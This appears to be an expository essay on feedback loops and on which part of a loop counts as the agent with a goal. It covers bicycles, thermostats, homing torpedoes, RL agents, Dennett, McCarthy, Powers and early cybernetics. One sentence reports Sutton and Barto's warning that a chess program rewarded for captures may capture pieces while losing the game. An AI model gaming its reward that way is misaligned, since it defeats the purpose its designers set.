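# Feedback loops between agents and their environments, and the problem of saying which part has the goal

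## Feedback loops, agents and goals: the basic ideas

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes what it later receives as input. A person riding a bicycle is part of one. When the bicycle starts to tip to the left, the rider feels it and turns the front wheel to the left, which brings the wheels back under her weight and stops the tipping. Now she feels something different, and steers differently. To say that she is keeping her balance is to claim that she does the steering and that she steers in order to stay upright. Claims of this kind are harder to defend for a heating system, a torpedo, a website that learns from its visitors or a program working on the internet than for a cyclist. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to work out what would make such a claim true, and they have not agreed.

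### The parts of a loop

Control engineers call the part that does the steering the *controller* (here the rider) and the part it steers the *plant* (here the bicycle). The *set-point*, or reference, is the value towards which the controller steers some quantity. For a rider on a straight road, the set-point is a lean of zero, but it changes in a bend because a rider who stayed upright would topple outwards. A *disturbance* is an outside influence, such as a gust of wind or a stone, that pushes the quantity away from the set-point. *Gain* is how strongly a part of the loop responds to a given change in its input. A rider with a high gain turns the handlebars a long way for a small lean.

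*Bicycle Dynamics and Control* (Åström, Klein and Lennartsson, 2005) presents a simple model in which the wheel turns in proportion to the lean. The bicycle stays up only if the gain exceeds a threshold. That threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at double the speed a quarter of the steering is enough. Too much gain can also be a problem, because riders act on slightly old information, and a big correction that arrives late can tip the bicycle over the other way. A study of motorcycles cited in the paper puts the delay at a tenth of a second for a push on the handlebars and three tenths for a lean of the upper body.

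A loop is *closed* when its output returns as input and *open* when it does not. The forum essay *Feedback is central to agency* illustrates the difference with a driverless car. The car could travel between two known places by following a list of turns fixed in advance, which is open-loop control, and it would arrive if nothing got in the way. When there are other vehicles on the road whose positions nobody knew beforehand, the turns have to depend on what the sensors detect. This feedback is central to the essay's account of an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the whole system moves towards a target in many different surroundings.

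That is a reasonable first idea of an agent, but it does not follow from feedback alone. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of the first chapter of a control textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems, connected so that each influences the other. This definition is symmetrical. The rider and the bicycle influence each other, and the definition does not identify either as the controller. Engineers seldom have to worry about this because they built or bought the controller and know which part it is.

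### The agent and its environment

AI researchers draw the same loop with different labels. An *agent* is a system that senses and acts, and that an observer can describe as steering towards a goal. The *environment* is everything in the loop that the observer does not count as the agent. The agent receives observations from the environment and takes actions that change it, which leads to new observations.

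Sutton and Barto (2018) use this picture throughout *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on programs that learn by trial and error. A footnote in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that they write "agent" and "environment" where engineers write "controller" and "plant" because the words mean something to more people. The chapter also adds a signal to the loop, the *reward*, which is a number that the agent receives after each action and learns to make as large as it can over the long run. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it turns what it has observed into actions.

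The same picture applies to current AI systems that operate a computer. ICLR Blogposts' *Key Definitions* (2026) treats operating systems, browsers and applications as the environment, and screenshots as observations that show only part of it. What an agent commands can also differ from what happens, so the textbook section *Agents and Environments* distinguishes commands from actions. For example, a purchasing program may order twelve rolls of paper and get none because the shop has run out.

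This picture requires someone to decide what counts as the agent before anything can be called an observation or an action. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this, and their rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. The boundary therefore usually falls well inside the skin. A person's muscles and skeleton are part of the environment, and so is the computation of reward, even when it happens in the person's own body. They add that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes. For a cyclist, it could be drawn at the tyres, at the handlebars or where the nerves leave the brain, and each choice would define a different agent. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the split between actions and observations can also shift as an agent's control grows. Philosophers have a much older dispute about whether a blind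 man's stick is part of him.

This is not a fault when the picture is used to set up a learning problem, but it means that nobody can use the picture to find an agent without already knowing where to look. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, instead started with a simulated universe that runs by the same law everywhere and asked what makes some regions of it agents. He found no accepted formal method for picking out even the *entities*, the lasting things that might turn out to be agents, and argued that the standard loop of perception and action was too restrictive a place to search for them.

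### Which part, and which goal?

We can ask of any loop which part is the agent and which goal that agent has. In ordinary talk we rarely separate these questions, because when we mention a goal we usually say whose it is. The bicycle example shows that answering one can leave the other unanswered.

If the goal is for a bicycle to stay upright, the rider is the obvious candidate for the agent, though the bicycle does a good deal of the balancing itself. When the frame leans, the tilt and shape of an ordinary front fork cause forces from the road to turn the wheel towards the lean. Åström and colleagues treat this as a feedback loop from lean to steering. In their simple model, the rider also pushes on the handlebars in proportion to the lean, so the rider's gain adds to the fork's. Someone who recorded only the lean and the angle of the wheel, at one speed, could work out the total gain but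 not how much of it came from the rider and how much from the fork.

One way to make progress is through an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes. In *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011) removed the rider. They pushed off an experimental bicycle, let it coast and hit it sideways on the frame. Above 2.3 metres per second (about 8 kilometres an hour), it recovered and rolled on upright. They suggested, with a "perhaps", that a self-stable bicycle is "something like a system with control, albeit self-imposed".

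That experiment shows that a bicycle can balance without a rider, but not which part of the bicycle keeps it upright. Most earlier writers had credited the gyroscopic effect of the spinning front wheel, or the way the wheel trails behind its steering axis like a castor on a shopping trolley. Kooijman and colleagues built their machine with neither, and it still balanced. They also found that misadjusting only the trail, the gyroscopic effect or the position of the mass at the front can make almost any self-stable bicycle unstable, and that changing any one of these can make many unstable designs stable. The best candidate for what keeps such a bicycle upright is therefore the whole bicycle, when it is moving fast enough.

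Suppose instead that we know the agent is the rider. As she cycles along a straight road, she may want to reach the station, keep up with a friend, or only avoid falling off. On this stretch, all three goals would produce much the same small movements of the handlebars. The same difficulty arises if a program replaces her. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a learning program two problems to solve at once, balancing a bicycle and driving it to a specific place. While such a program is heading straight for that place, an observer who sees only the handlebars cannot tell whether a given correction serves to keep the bicycle upright or to reach the destination.

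The observer would learn more by knocking the bicycle from the side. Kooijman and colleagues' equations describe leaning and steering, but they include nothing that restores the original direction of travel. A riderless bicycle that recovers from a knock may therefore end up travelling in a new direction. If a bicycle regains its balance and also turns back towards the station, something in the loop is doing more than a frame and fork can.

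Biehl's thesis formally separates the two questions. It defines entities, action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals. Biehl thinks the entity has to be identified first, because an observer who cannot tell which actions belong to the same thing over time has no record in which a goal could show up. That seems right, though in practice people often guess at a goal first and then look for its owner.

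### What it means to have a goal

A further difficulty is that people who attribute a goal to a system may mean quite different things by it.

Some people use "goal" to mean a target stored inside the system. A car's cruise control stores the chosen speed as a setting, and changing the setting makes the car settle at a different speed. The cyclist's destination is presumably somewhere in her brain, even if nobody could point to the spot. The riderless bicycle stores no target. It settles upright because the forces balance there, and it has no setting that would make it settle at a lean of ten degrees. To test for a goal in this sense, one would open the system up, find the supposed target and change it.

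Others mean that somebody made the system for a purpose, or that a process of selection shaped it for one. The evidence for a goal in this sense is the system's history. Kooijman and colleagues describe the common bicycle as the product of an evolutionary and mostly incremental process, so in this sense the shape of the fork may be *for* stability even if no builder ever understood how it worked. Oddly, an exact copy of the bicycle that came together by accident would behave in the same way but have no purpose. Some philosophers accept this, and others take it as a reason to look for another account of purpose.

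Saying that a system has a goal can also mean only that it is easiest to predict as if it sought that goal. The best-known version of this view is the *intentional stance* of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed it from the early 1970s and set it out at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. His favourite example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the state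 of its circuits, but a decent player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail. He considered the objection that this test is too permissive, since one could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to. He answered that talk of wanting gives us no predictive power we did not already have. The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. The machine would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a person is, yet Block judged it to have no intelligence at all, which suggests that a system's internal workings matter too.

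The stance helps a little in predicting what a riderless bicycle will do. "It wants to stay up" correctly predicts that the bicycle will recover from a sideways blow. But below about 2 metres per second the bicycle starts to fall, whereas something that wanted to stay up would speed up if it could. Mechanics predicts both the recovery and the fall. For the rider, the stance works better than mechanics. "She wants to stay up" covers her steering, her pedalling and the foot she puts down at the traffic lights, and nobody could predict all that from a physical description of her.

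These meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Sutton and Barto warn that if programmers reward a chess program for capturing pieces, it may find ways to capture them even if that loses the game. The programmers built it to win, but an opponent would predict its moves better by assuming that it aims to capture pieces. *Feedback is central to agency* gives the example of trees, which regrow lost limbs and grow their roots toward a water source that has moved, as far as anyone knows without any internal search for a plan. It is natural to predict a tree's behavior as if it sought water, and selection explains why that works, but it would be rash to infer that the tree contains a representation of its goal.

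### Why the answer matters

The most immediate reason to care which part has the goal is that knowing this helps us predict what will happen. While the bicycle runs smoothly, the prediction is the same whether the rider or the fork is doing the balancing. When it slows to a walking pace, the predictions differ, because only the rider can change what she does.

The right repair also depends on the answer. The US Department of Transportation once commissioned a motorcycle that steered with its rear wheel, hoping it would be safer, but according to an account that Åström and colleagues quote, no one could ride it. In their simple model of rear steering, the machine is unstable at every speed and every gain when the rider steers in proportion to the lean, which suggests why. More practice would have been the wrong remedy, since the problem was in the plant, here the motorcycle. (Kooijman and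 colleagues did find a rear-steered design that is self-stable, so rear steering itself need not be the problem.) When a frightened child grips a bicycle's handlebars rigidly, the problem is her grip, because the bicycle would help to keep itself upright if she loosened it.

Responsibility also depends partly on which part of the loop was in control and what its goal was. If a cyclist runs into a pedestrian, it matters whether she was steering or a badly made fork had jammed, and if she was steering, whether she meant to hit him. Neither fact alone settles who is to blame. People don't blame a fork, no matter how much of the balancing it does, but they may blame the firm that made it.

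The simplest cases are a thermostat, a torpedo and a laboratory machine, whose parts an engineer can list. Next come people and animals in experiments. The last cases are recommender systems, chat assistants and AI agents on the internet, where it is hard even to count the agents.

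## The thermostat: which side of the loop is in control?

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns a heater on and off. The loop has so few parts that we can write it all down, yet people still disagree about which part is in control.

It is easiest to begin with a heater whose output is proportional to the error, meaning the gap between the set-point and the room's temperature. Call the set-point R, the room's temperature T, and the temperature the room would have with no heating D. The gain K is the number of degrees of warming that the heater supplies for each degree of error, once the room has settled. The heater then adds K(R − T) degrees to the unheated temperature:

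T = D + K(R − T)

T appears on both sides because the loop is closed. Solving for it gives

T = (D + K R) / (1 + K)

Suppose that K is 9 and R is 20. When D is 10, the room settles at 19. The error is one degree, which produces nine degrees of heating. If D falls to 0, the room settles at 18, so a ten-degree drop outdoors lowers the room temperature by only one degree. Raising R by 1 raises T by 0.9. The room never quite reaches the set-point, because this kind of heater produces no heat when the error is zero.

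The equation also gives the room's temperature as a weighted average of D and R, with weights of 1 and K, so the temperature depends on both the weather and the dial. *Systems Theory in Design* (Dubberly, 2020) reproduces a diagram by the systems analyst Donella Meadows that makes the same point with two loops. In one, the gap between the desired and actual temperatures drives heat in from the furnace. In the other, the gap between the inside and outside temperatures drives heat out through the walls. Meadows wrote that the outside temperature "also" regulates the room. K measures the strength of the first loop relative to the second, so insulating the loft raises K even if the thermostat stays the same.

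Household thermostats mostly switch the heater fully on or fully off instead. In the mechanical kind that Dubberly describes, a coil made of two metals bends towards a contact screw as the room cools, closing a circuit, and bends away as the room warms, breaking it. A lever sets the desired temperature by moving the coil closer to the screw or further from it. Because the heater is either fully on or off, the temperature swings around the setting. Hunn complains in *Microsoft's Fear Of Missing Out* that on/off control always overheats a house, whereas proportional control reduces the heating as the room approaches the desired temperature. The equation above is an idealisation for most homes, but the loop has the same structure with either kind of control.

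### Does the room control the thermostat?

In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville (1982) argued that the usual description, in which the thermostat controls the heating system, covers only half of the loop. The air temperature makes the thermostat switch, and the heating partly determines that temperature, so the heating system "at least partially" controls the thermostat. Glanville concluded that being the controller is a role, and that which part has it depends on the observer's point of view.

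A factory might test a new thermostat in a chamber where a technician warms and cools the air until the contact flips. Anyone watching would say that the air was controlling the thermostat, although the coil bends just as it would in a living room.

Still, Glanville's argument shows only that the room and the thermostat influence each other. To say that the room controls the thermostat *as much as* the thermostat controls the room, we would need to measure the influence in each direction.

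### Agents and environments as mirror images

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) supplies such a measure. Its definitions of the two sides of the loop are very general. An agent is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next action based on the history of actions and observations, and an environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation based on the same history. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. A thermostat's actions are its commands to the heater, and its observations are its temperature readings. If we treat the room as the agent, those readings are its actions and the commands are its observations.

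Their measure builds on *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. It is a refinement of *mutual information*, which is how much we would learn about one thing by learning another. The unit is the bit, the amount we learn from the toss of a fair coin. For two sequences X and Y, each n steps long, the directed information from X to Y is

I(X → Y) = the sum, for i from 1 to n, of I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

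Each term measures how much someone who already knows the earlier Ys would learn about the next Y from the Xs up to that point. Knowing the earlier Ys matters because the next Y may just depend on them, and that dependence should not be attributed to X.

The mutual information between the whole sequences equals the directed information from X to Y plus the directed information from Y back to X, where the second term counts only the Ys that came before each X. This conservation law means that the two directions together account for all the information the sequences share.

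Abel and colleagues extend the measure to any two stretches of time and use it to define two properties. An agent's *empowerment* is the directed information from its actions to its observations, and its *plasticity* is the directed information from its observations to its actions. Both definitions also take a maximum, which matters below. The paper then proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the reverse. The proof is short because the agent's observations are the environment's actions and vice versa, so the two terms name one quantity. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player's actions are the other's observations, so Bob's power to influence Alice is the same as her openness to his influence. The result is harder to accept when the environment is a living room than when it is another person.

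A two-step example shows what the measure detects. A thermostat's first command, A1, is on or off with equal chance. The first reading, O1, is warm or cool with equal chance and does not depend on A1, perhaps because somebody may have left a door open. The thermostat's second command, A2, is on if O1 was cool and off if O1 was warm. The heater is powerful, so the second reading, O2, is warm if A2 was on and cool if A2 was off.

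We start with the direction from commands to readings. The first term is 0 because A1 and O1 are independent. The second term is how much someone who knew O1 would learn about O2 from the commands. This is also 0, because O1 fixes A2, and A2 fixes O2. The total is 0 bits.

In the other direction, someone who knew only A1 would have to guess A2, but learning O1 would make them certain of it, so O1 gives them 1 bit of information about A2. The mutual information between the commands and the readings is also 1 bit, as the conservation law requires.

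By this measure, influence runs only from the readings to the commands. But switching the heater by hand at the second step would change O2. The measure misses this effect because the thermostat always follows its rule, so the same reading is never followed by different commands.

Abel and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information that *any* agent in a given set could achieve in that environment. By this definition, the empowerment available in the thermostat's position is 1 bit, though the thermostat itself scores 0. If a controller ignores the reading and tosses a coin for A2, O1 doesn't help predict O2, but A2 determines O2, so the directed information is 1 bit. No controller could do better, because A1 has no effect on O1 and a reading with two possible values carries at most one bit. Philippe Capdepuy had already distinguished potential from actual information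 flows in this way in his 2011 thesis. The coin-tossing controller achieves the maximum but would be useless for heating a house, because empowerment in this sense measures what could be done from a certain place in the loop, not how well anything steers.

The maximum does not favour the thermostat over the room either. Plasticity is defined as a maximum over possible environments, and in the example it comes to 1 bit as well. We are left with 1 bit each way. (The two maxima come from different pairings of controller and room, so they need not obey the conservation law together.)

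Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, found the same pattern in a computed case. They searched for the policy with the most plasticity in a test problem with two states and two actions, and found one that takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, much as a thermostat heats a room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. This policy scored about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 of empowerment. Zero empowerment cannot mean that the actions had no effect, because in state 1 the action completely determines what happens next. The policy with the most empowerment chooses its actions at random in both states.

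Two other features of the measure make it a doubtful guide to control. First, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. A thermostat in a sealed room with no weather and no doors would score zero even while its contact opened and closed all day with the temperature. Abel and colleagues admit that this may look puzzling, but answer that such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent has nothing to react to. They suggest deliberate interventions as one way to give the environment alternatives. Second, a high score need not involve any learning. A thermostat's coil bends with the temperature in the same way however long it has been in use. Because plain reaction can also produce a high value, *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes reporting plasticity alongside a separate measure of how much the system has changed internally.

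Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. With the maxima in place, the thermostat meets this condition, but so does the room, because the room's plasticity equals the thermostat's empowerment and vice versa. Even if this is a good definition of agency, we can't use it to decide which side of a loop is the agent.

### Unequal gains

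The American control theorist William Powers thought that the symmetry was superficial. In a short essay of 1988, which appears in Powers (1989), *Living Control Systems*, he reduced the loop to two equations:

a = K(r + p)

p = E(a + d)

One side produces the output a = K(p + r) and the other produces p = E(a + d), where K and E are the gains and r and d are independent inputs. For the loop to be stable, one gain must be positive and the other negative. If both gains are very large, each side forces the other's output to match its own independent input (apart from a minus sign), and control is mutual. If K is large and E is around one, p still follows r, but a depends on both r and d. Powers wrote that "organisms control environments, but not vice versa." He identified the side with the large gain as the organism, because organisms amplify their inputs and environments normally do not.

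The heated room fits his second case. The thermostat has a gain of 9, the room adds up the warmth it gets from outside and from the heater, and R and D are the loose inputs. This is what happens when one of them changes by ten degrees:

| Set-point R | Unheated temperature D | Heating supplied | Room temperature T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 30 | 10 | 18 | 28 |

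The last column shows the asymmetry. The room's temperature changes by nine degrees when the dial moves by ten, but by only one when the weather changes by ten. The heating doubles in both cases. If nobody touches the dial, the heating mostly follows the weather, which is one reason a controller's output can be a poor guide to what it controls. So Powers was a little imprecise when he wrote that the disturbance has less effect on the organism than the organism's reference has on the environment, because the weather has a large effect on the thermostat's output. The difference is that the thermostat holds the temperature fairly steady when the weather changes, whereas the weather cannot hold the thermostat's output steady when somebody turns the dial.

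His comparison of the two gains also depends on the units. If 100 watts warm the room by one degree, the room's gain is 0.01 degrees per watt. The thermostat's gain is 900 watts per degree, so the thermostat looks far more sensitive. In kilowatts, the room looks more sensitive, because its gain is 10 and the thermostat's is 0.9, though the product is still 9. I would therefore base the argument on the table, where changes in the dial and the weather are both in degrees.

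 The thermostat protects one quantity from outside influence, and the room protects none.

### Energy, the dial and the designer

Another possible difference is where the energy comes from, but this only separates the signalling parts of the loop from the heavy machinery, without picking out one part as the controller. In North American homes, the thermostat usually switches a low-voltage circuit that operates relays in the heating equipment, and a transformer limits the current in that circuit (Crawford, 2022). A very small flow of energy thus directs a very large one. This explains the gain, because without fuel K falls to zero and T equals D. It also looks like a mark of a controller, but every relay between the thermostat and the furnace also directs a large current with a small one.

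A more promising difference is that the thermostat has a set-point that we can change while leaving everything else alone. Powers gives the example of a home where a small computer lowers the setting from 68 to 62 degrees Fahrenheit at night. The furnace goes on and off as needed, and he thought the steady temperature, not the furnace, was the evidence of purpose. Yet D can change on its own too. Somebody could open a window, or wheel a caravan with its heater running from a warm garage into the snow. A separate adjustable number is therefore not enough to make something a controller. Some quantity in the loop must also follow that number closely despite other influences, which brings us back to the table.

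Joslyn (1995) agreed that control actively maintains an equilibrium against disturbances, but asserted that it also requires semantic relations, in which something in the system stands for something else. The bend of the coil might stand for the air temperature, and the position of the lever for the temperature somebody wants. It is hard to find anything in a wall or a draught that stands for something in this way. But the coil would bend in the same way if nobody had ever printed a scale on the case, so it is not clear that the meaning contributes to the control.

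Finally, somebody designed the thermostat to control the temperature, and nobody designed the weather. This matches how engineers talk, and it explains why the roles seemed to reverse in the test chamber, where the technician had a different purpose. But a device can fail to control anything even though its designer intended it to. If an electrician mistakenly connects a heating thermostat to a cooler, it will switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold and make the room colder. The device cannot correct the mistake, though its designer or the electrician would. A causal test for this kind of adaptation therefore does not count a finished thermostat as an agent unless we include the process that produced it.

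Glanville was right that an observer decides which quantity to ask about. But once we ask about the room's temperature, anyone can turn the dial, open a window and see which affects it more, so none of these differences depends on the observer's point of view in quite the way he suggested.

### Whose goal is the set-point?

Even if the thermostat is the controller, the goal might belong to the device, to the householder or to the maker.

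The thermostat stores the target temperature. The position of its lever determines where the room's temperature settles, even when nobody is home. But the device only holds the temperature steady at its own sensor. If someone puts a lamp under it, the thermostat will keep that corner at 20 degrees while the rest of the room goes cold. So if it has a goal, that goal is narrower than keeping the room warm.

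The householder wants to be comfortable, and she uses the set-point to get there. With the proportional heater above, if she wants 20 degrees when D is 10, she has to set the dial to about 21.1, so the dial doesn't show the temperature she wants. If she falls ill and feels cold at 20 degrees, she will turn it up further. She is part of a second loop around the first, in which the thermostat's setting is one of the things she adjusts. Powers thought a person's nervous system was organised in the same way, with higher control systems acting by changing the reference signals of lower ones.

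The maker probably had no temperature in mind for this particular room. She wanted a device that would hold whatever temperature a customer chose, within limits she had set. The scale on the thermostat in Dubberly's slides runs from 50 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit, so a householder who wanted 40 could not choose it.

We can tell these goals apart by looking for cases where they conflict. The device's target conflicts with the householder's in the case of the lamp, and the householder's conflicts with the maker's at the end of the scale. On an ordinary evening, all three lead to the same temperature, so speaking of "the" goal of the system does little harm.

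### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to a thermostat as well as a goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does it conservatively. He allowed a simple thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. Its goal is that the room should be all right. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

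McCarthy used the thermostat as a simple case for trying out the method of ascribing beliefs to machines. He did not think anyone needed the method to understand a thermostat. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward when we know a machine's structure, but it is most useful when we don't. Even a programmer who knows a program perfectly often can't observe its state at a given moment, and the easiest way to express what she does know may be to say what the program believes.

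In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and calls the claim that it had three his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for the computer. His serious objection, from 1980, was that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is false. This will persuade people who are already sure that thermostats have no beliefs. McCarthy could reply that he was proposing a use of the word "belief", which might be a good one even if it surprised us.

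Dennett's position was closer to McCarthy's, but he worried more about what the beliefs would be *about*. *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether he has a certain virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether he has style. Dennett wanted to keep something of both, and used the thermostat to explain how. A thermostat's mechanism, if connected to a float and a valve, would regulate the water in a tank. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat, so saying it believes the room is too cold credits it with too much. As the thermostat gains more ways to sense the room and act on it, fewer other situations fit its internal states, and eventually we will want to say that those states represent this room. Dennett held that there is no exact moment at which this becomes true, and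 that the difference is one of degree, though a very large one.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, accepted much of this but wanted a stricter test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers the claim that a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be 65. He compares this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so saying that the animal wants food unites facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. An ordinary thermostat does not pass this test, because the bending of the coil explains every closing of the switch. Thermostats with coils and thermostats with electronic sensors share no mechanism, but we can describe what they have in common without mentioning wants, by saying that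 each closes its switch when the temperature is below the setting.

Bennett's test also applies to the room. If we can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, we can equally say that the room wants to be as cold as the street, and correctly predict that it will cool when the heating stops. But the flow of heat through the walls fully explains the cooling, just as the coil explains what the thermostat does. The two begin to differ in this respect only if we improve the thermostat as Dennett suggests. If it could also light a fire when the furnace failed, or close an open window, no single mechanism would explain all the ways it reached the same temperature, while the room would still only lose heat.

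## The homing torpedo: can feedback define purpose?

A thermostat only has to hold a temperature steady, whereas a homing torpedo pursues a ship that may turn away from it, so most people would more readily say that the torpedo has a purpose. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that the torpedo does have a purpose, and that feedback gives it that purpose.

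The idea grew out of a problem in gunnery. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gunner has to aim where the bomber will be when the shell arrives. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict this position from tracking data, and Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to that work. Predicting a straight path was easy, but pilots under fire swerve. Wiener and Bigelow hoped to find a pattern in the swerving, because a pilot steers by the difference between where his aircraft is heading and where he wants it to head, and a heavy aircraft responds late. A gunner tracking the bomber through his sights also works to reduce a difference, in his case between his aim and the target. So they modelled both men as feedback devices, using mathematics that could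 equally have described a motor turning the gun.

Feedback devices are prone to overcorrecting, so that each swing is wider than the last. Suppose a torpedo is 8 degrees off course and once a second turns back by some multiple of its latest error. If the multiple is a half, the error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If the multiple is two and a half, the torpedo swings to 12 degrees off on the other side, then 18 on the first side, then 27 on the other. Wiener and Bigelow had met this kind of growing oscillation in machines and asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything like it happened to people. Rosenblueth answered at once that it did, as Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*. The condition is called purpose tremor, and it often goes with an injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass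 of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to classify behaviour of every kind. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the paper "the first great paper on cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines (quoted in Gaian Systems, *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*). The three men looked only at an object's inputs (outside events that change it) and outputs (changes it makes in its surroundings). They left its materials and inner workings to another kind of study, which let them classify torpedoes and cats in one scheme.

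"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, then narrows this down in steps, beginning with the source of energy. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for what it does, and *passive* if the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone or a bird soars on the wind.

They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but argued that nobody has to interpret his own voluntary acts. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects the drinking, not the muscle contractions that follow.

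Rosenblueth and his co-authors next divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses *negative* feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour and restrains movements that would overshoot the goal. In an amplifier, by contrast, feedback can strengthen the original signal. They reserved the word *teleological* for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but does without this feedback, because the strike is over before a nerve signal could travel from the eye through the brain to the muscles and correct it.

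"Teleology" was a bold word to choose. It means explanation by purposes, which scientists had come to distrust because a goal lies in the future. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* notes that, on a mechanistic view, it seems mystical for a state that does not yet exist to influence the present. Feedback removes the mystery because the error that moves the rudder exists in the present.

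Finally, they distinguished predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. An anti-aircraft gunner faces much the same problem. They thought people might differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage.

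### A torpedo, a clock and a roulette wheel

A simple homing torpedo might have a microphone on each side. When the noise of a ship's propellers is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the noise is equal on both sides. If the ship changes course, the two sides differ again and the torpedo follows. Its behaviour is active because it carries its own power. It is purposeful because it can end in a definite place in relation to another object, and teleological because the error, the difference in loudness, controls the rudder all the way. The torpedo always points at the present source of the noise and does not predict where the ship will be, so in this respect it resembles the amoeba more than the cat.

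A clock also carries its own power, and somebody designed it for a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded it because its movement is not directed towards any specific final condition. They excluded guns because people can fire them at nothing in particular, so reaching a target is not part of how a gun works. A roulette wheel was an even clearer case because its makers try to ensure that it favours no result.

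The word "strive" needs explaining, because an accurate clock also keeps a definite correlation in time with the sun. The difference is easier to see if we interfere. The torpedo changes course to follow the ship when it moves, but if someone puts the clock back ten minutes, it stays ten minutes slow. A radio-controlled clock, which resets its hands by a broadcast signal, would qualify as purposeful, which seems reasonable.

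### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In 1950, the journal Philosophy of Science published his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder in a single issue.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that if behaviour is any change in relation to surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained that nobody had defined "correlation", which ordinarily covers almost any mutual relationship. Nahas reports two of his counterexamples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January would count as purposeful, because its movement ends in a definite correlation with an event. A roulette wheel would also count as purposeful if somebody added a weight that made it tend to stop in one place.

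In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour and gave the weighted wheel and a compass needle as examples. But they still held that we must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver.

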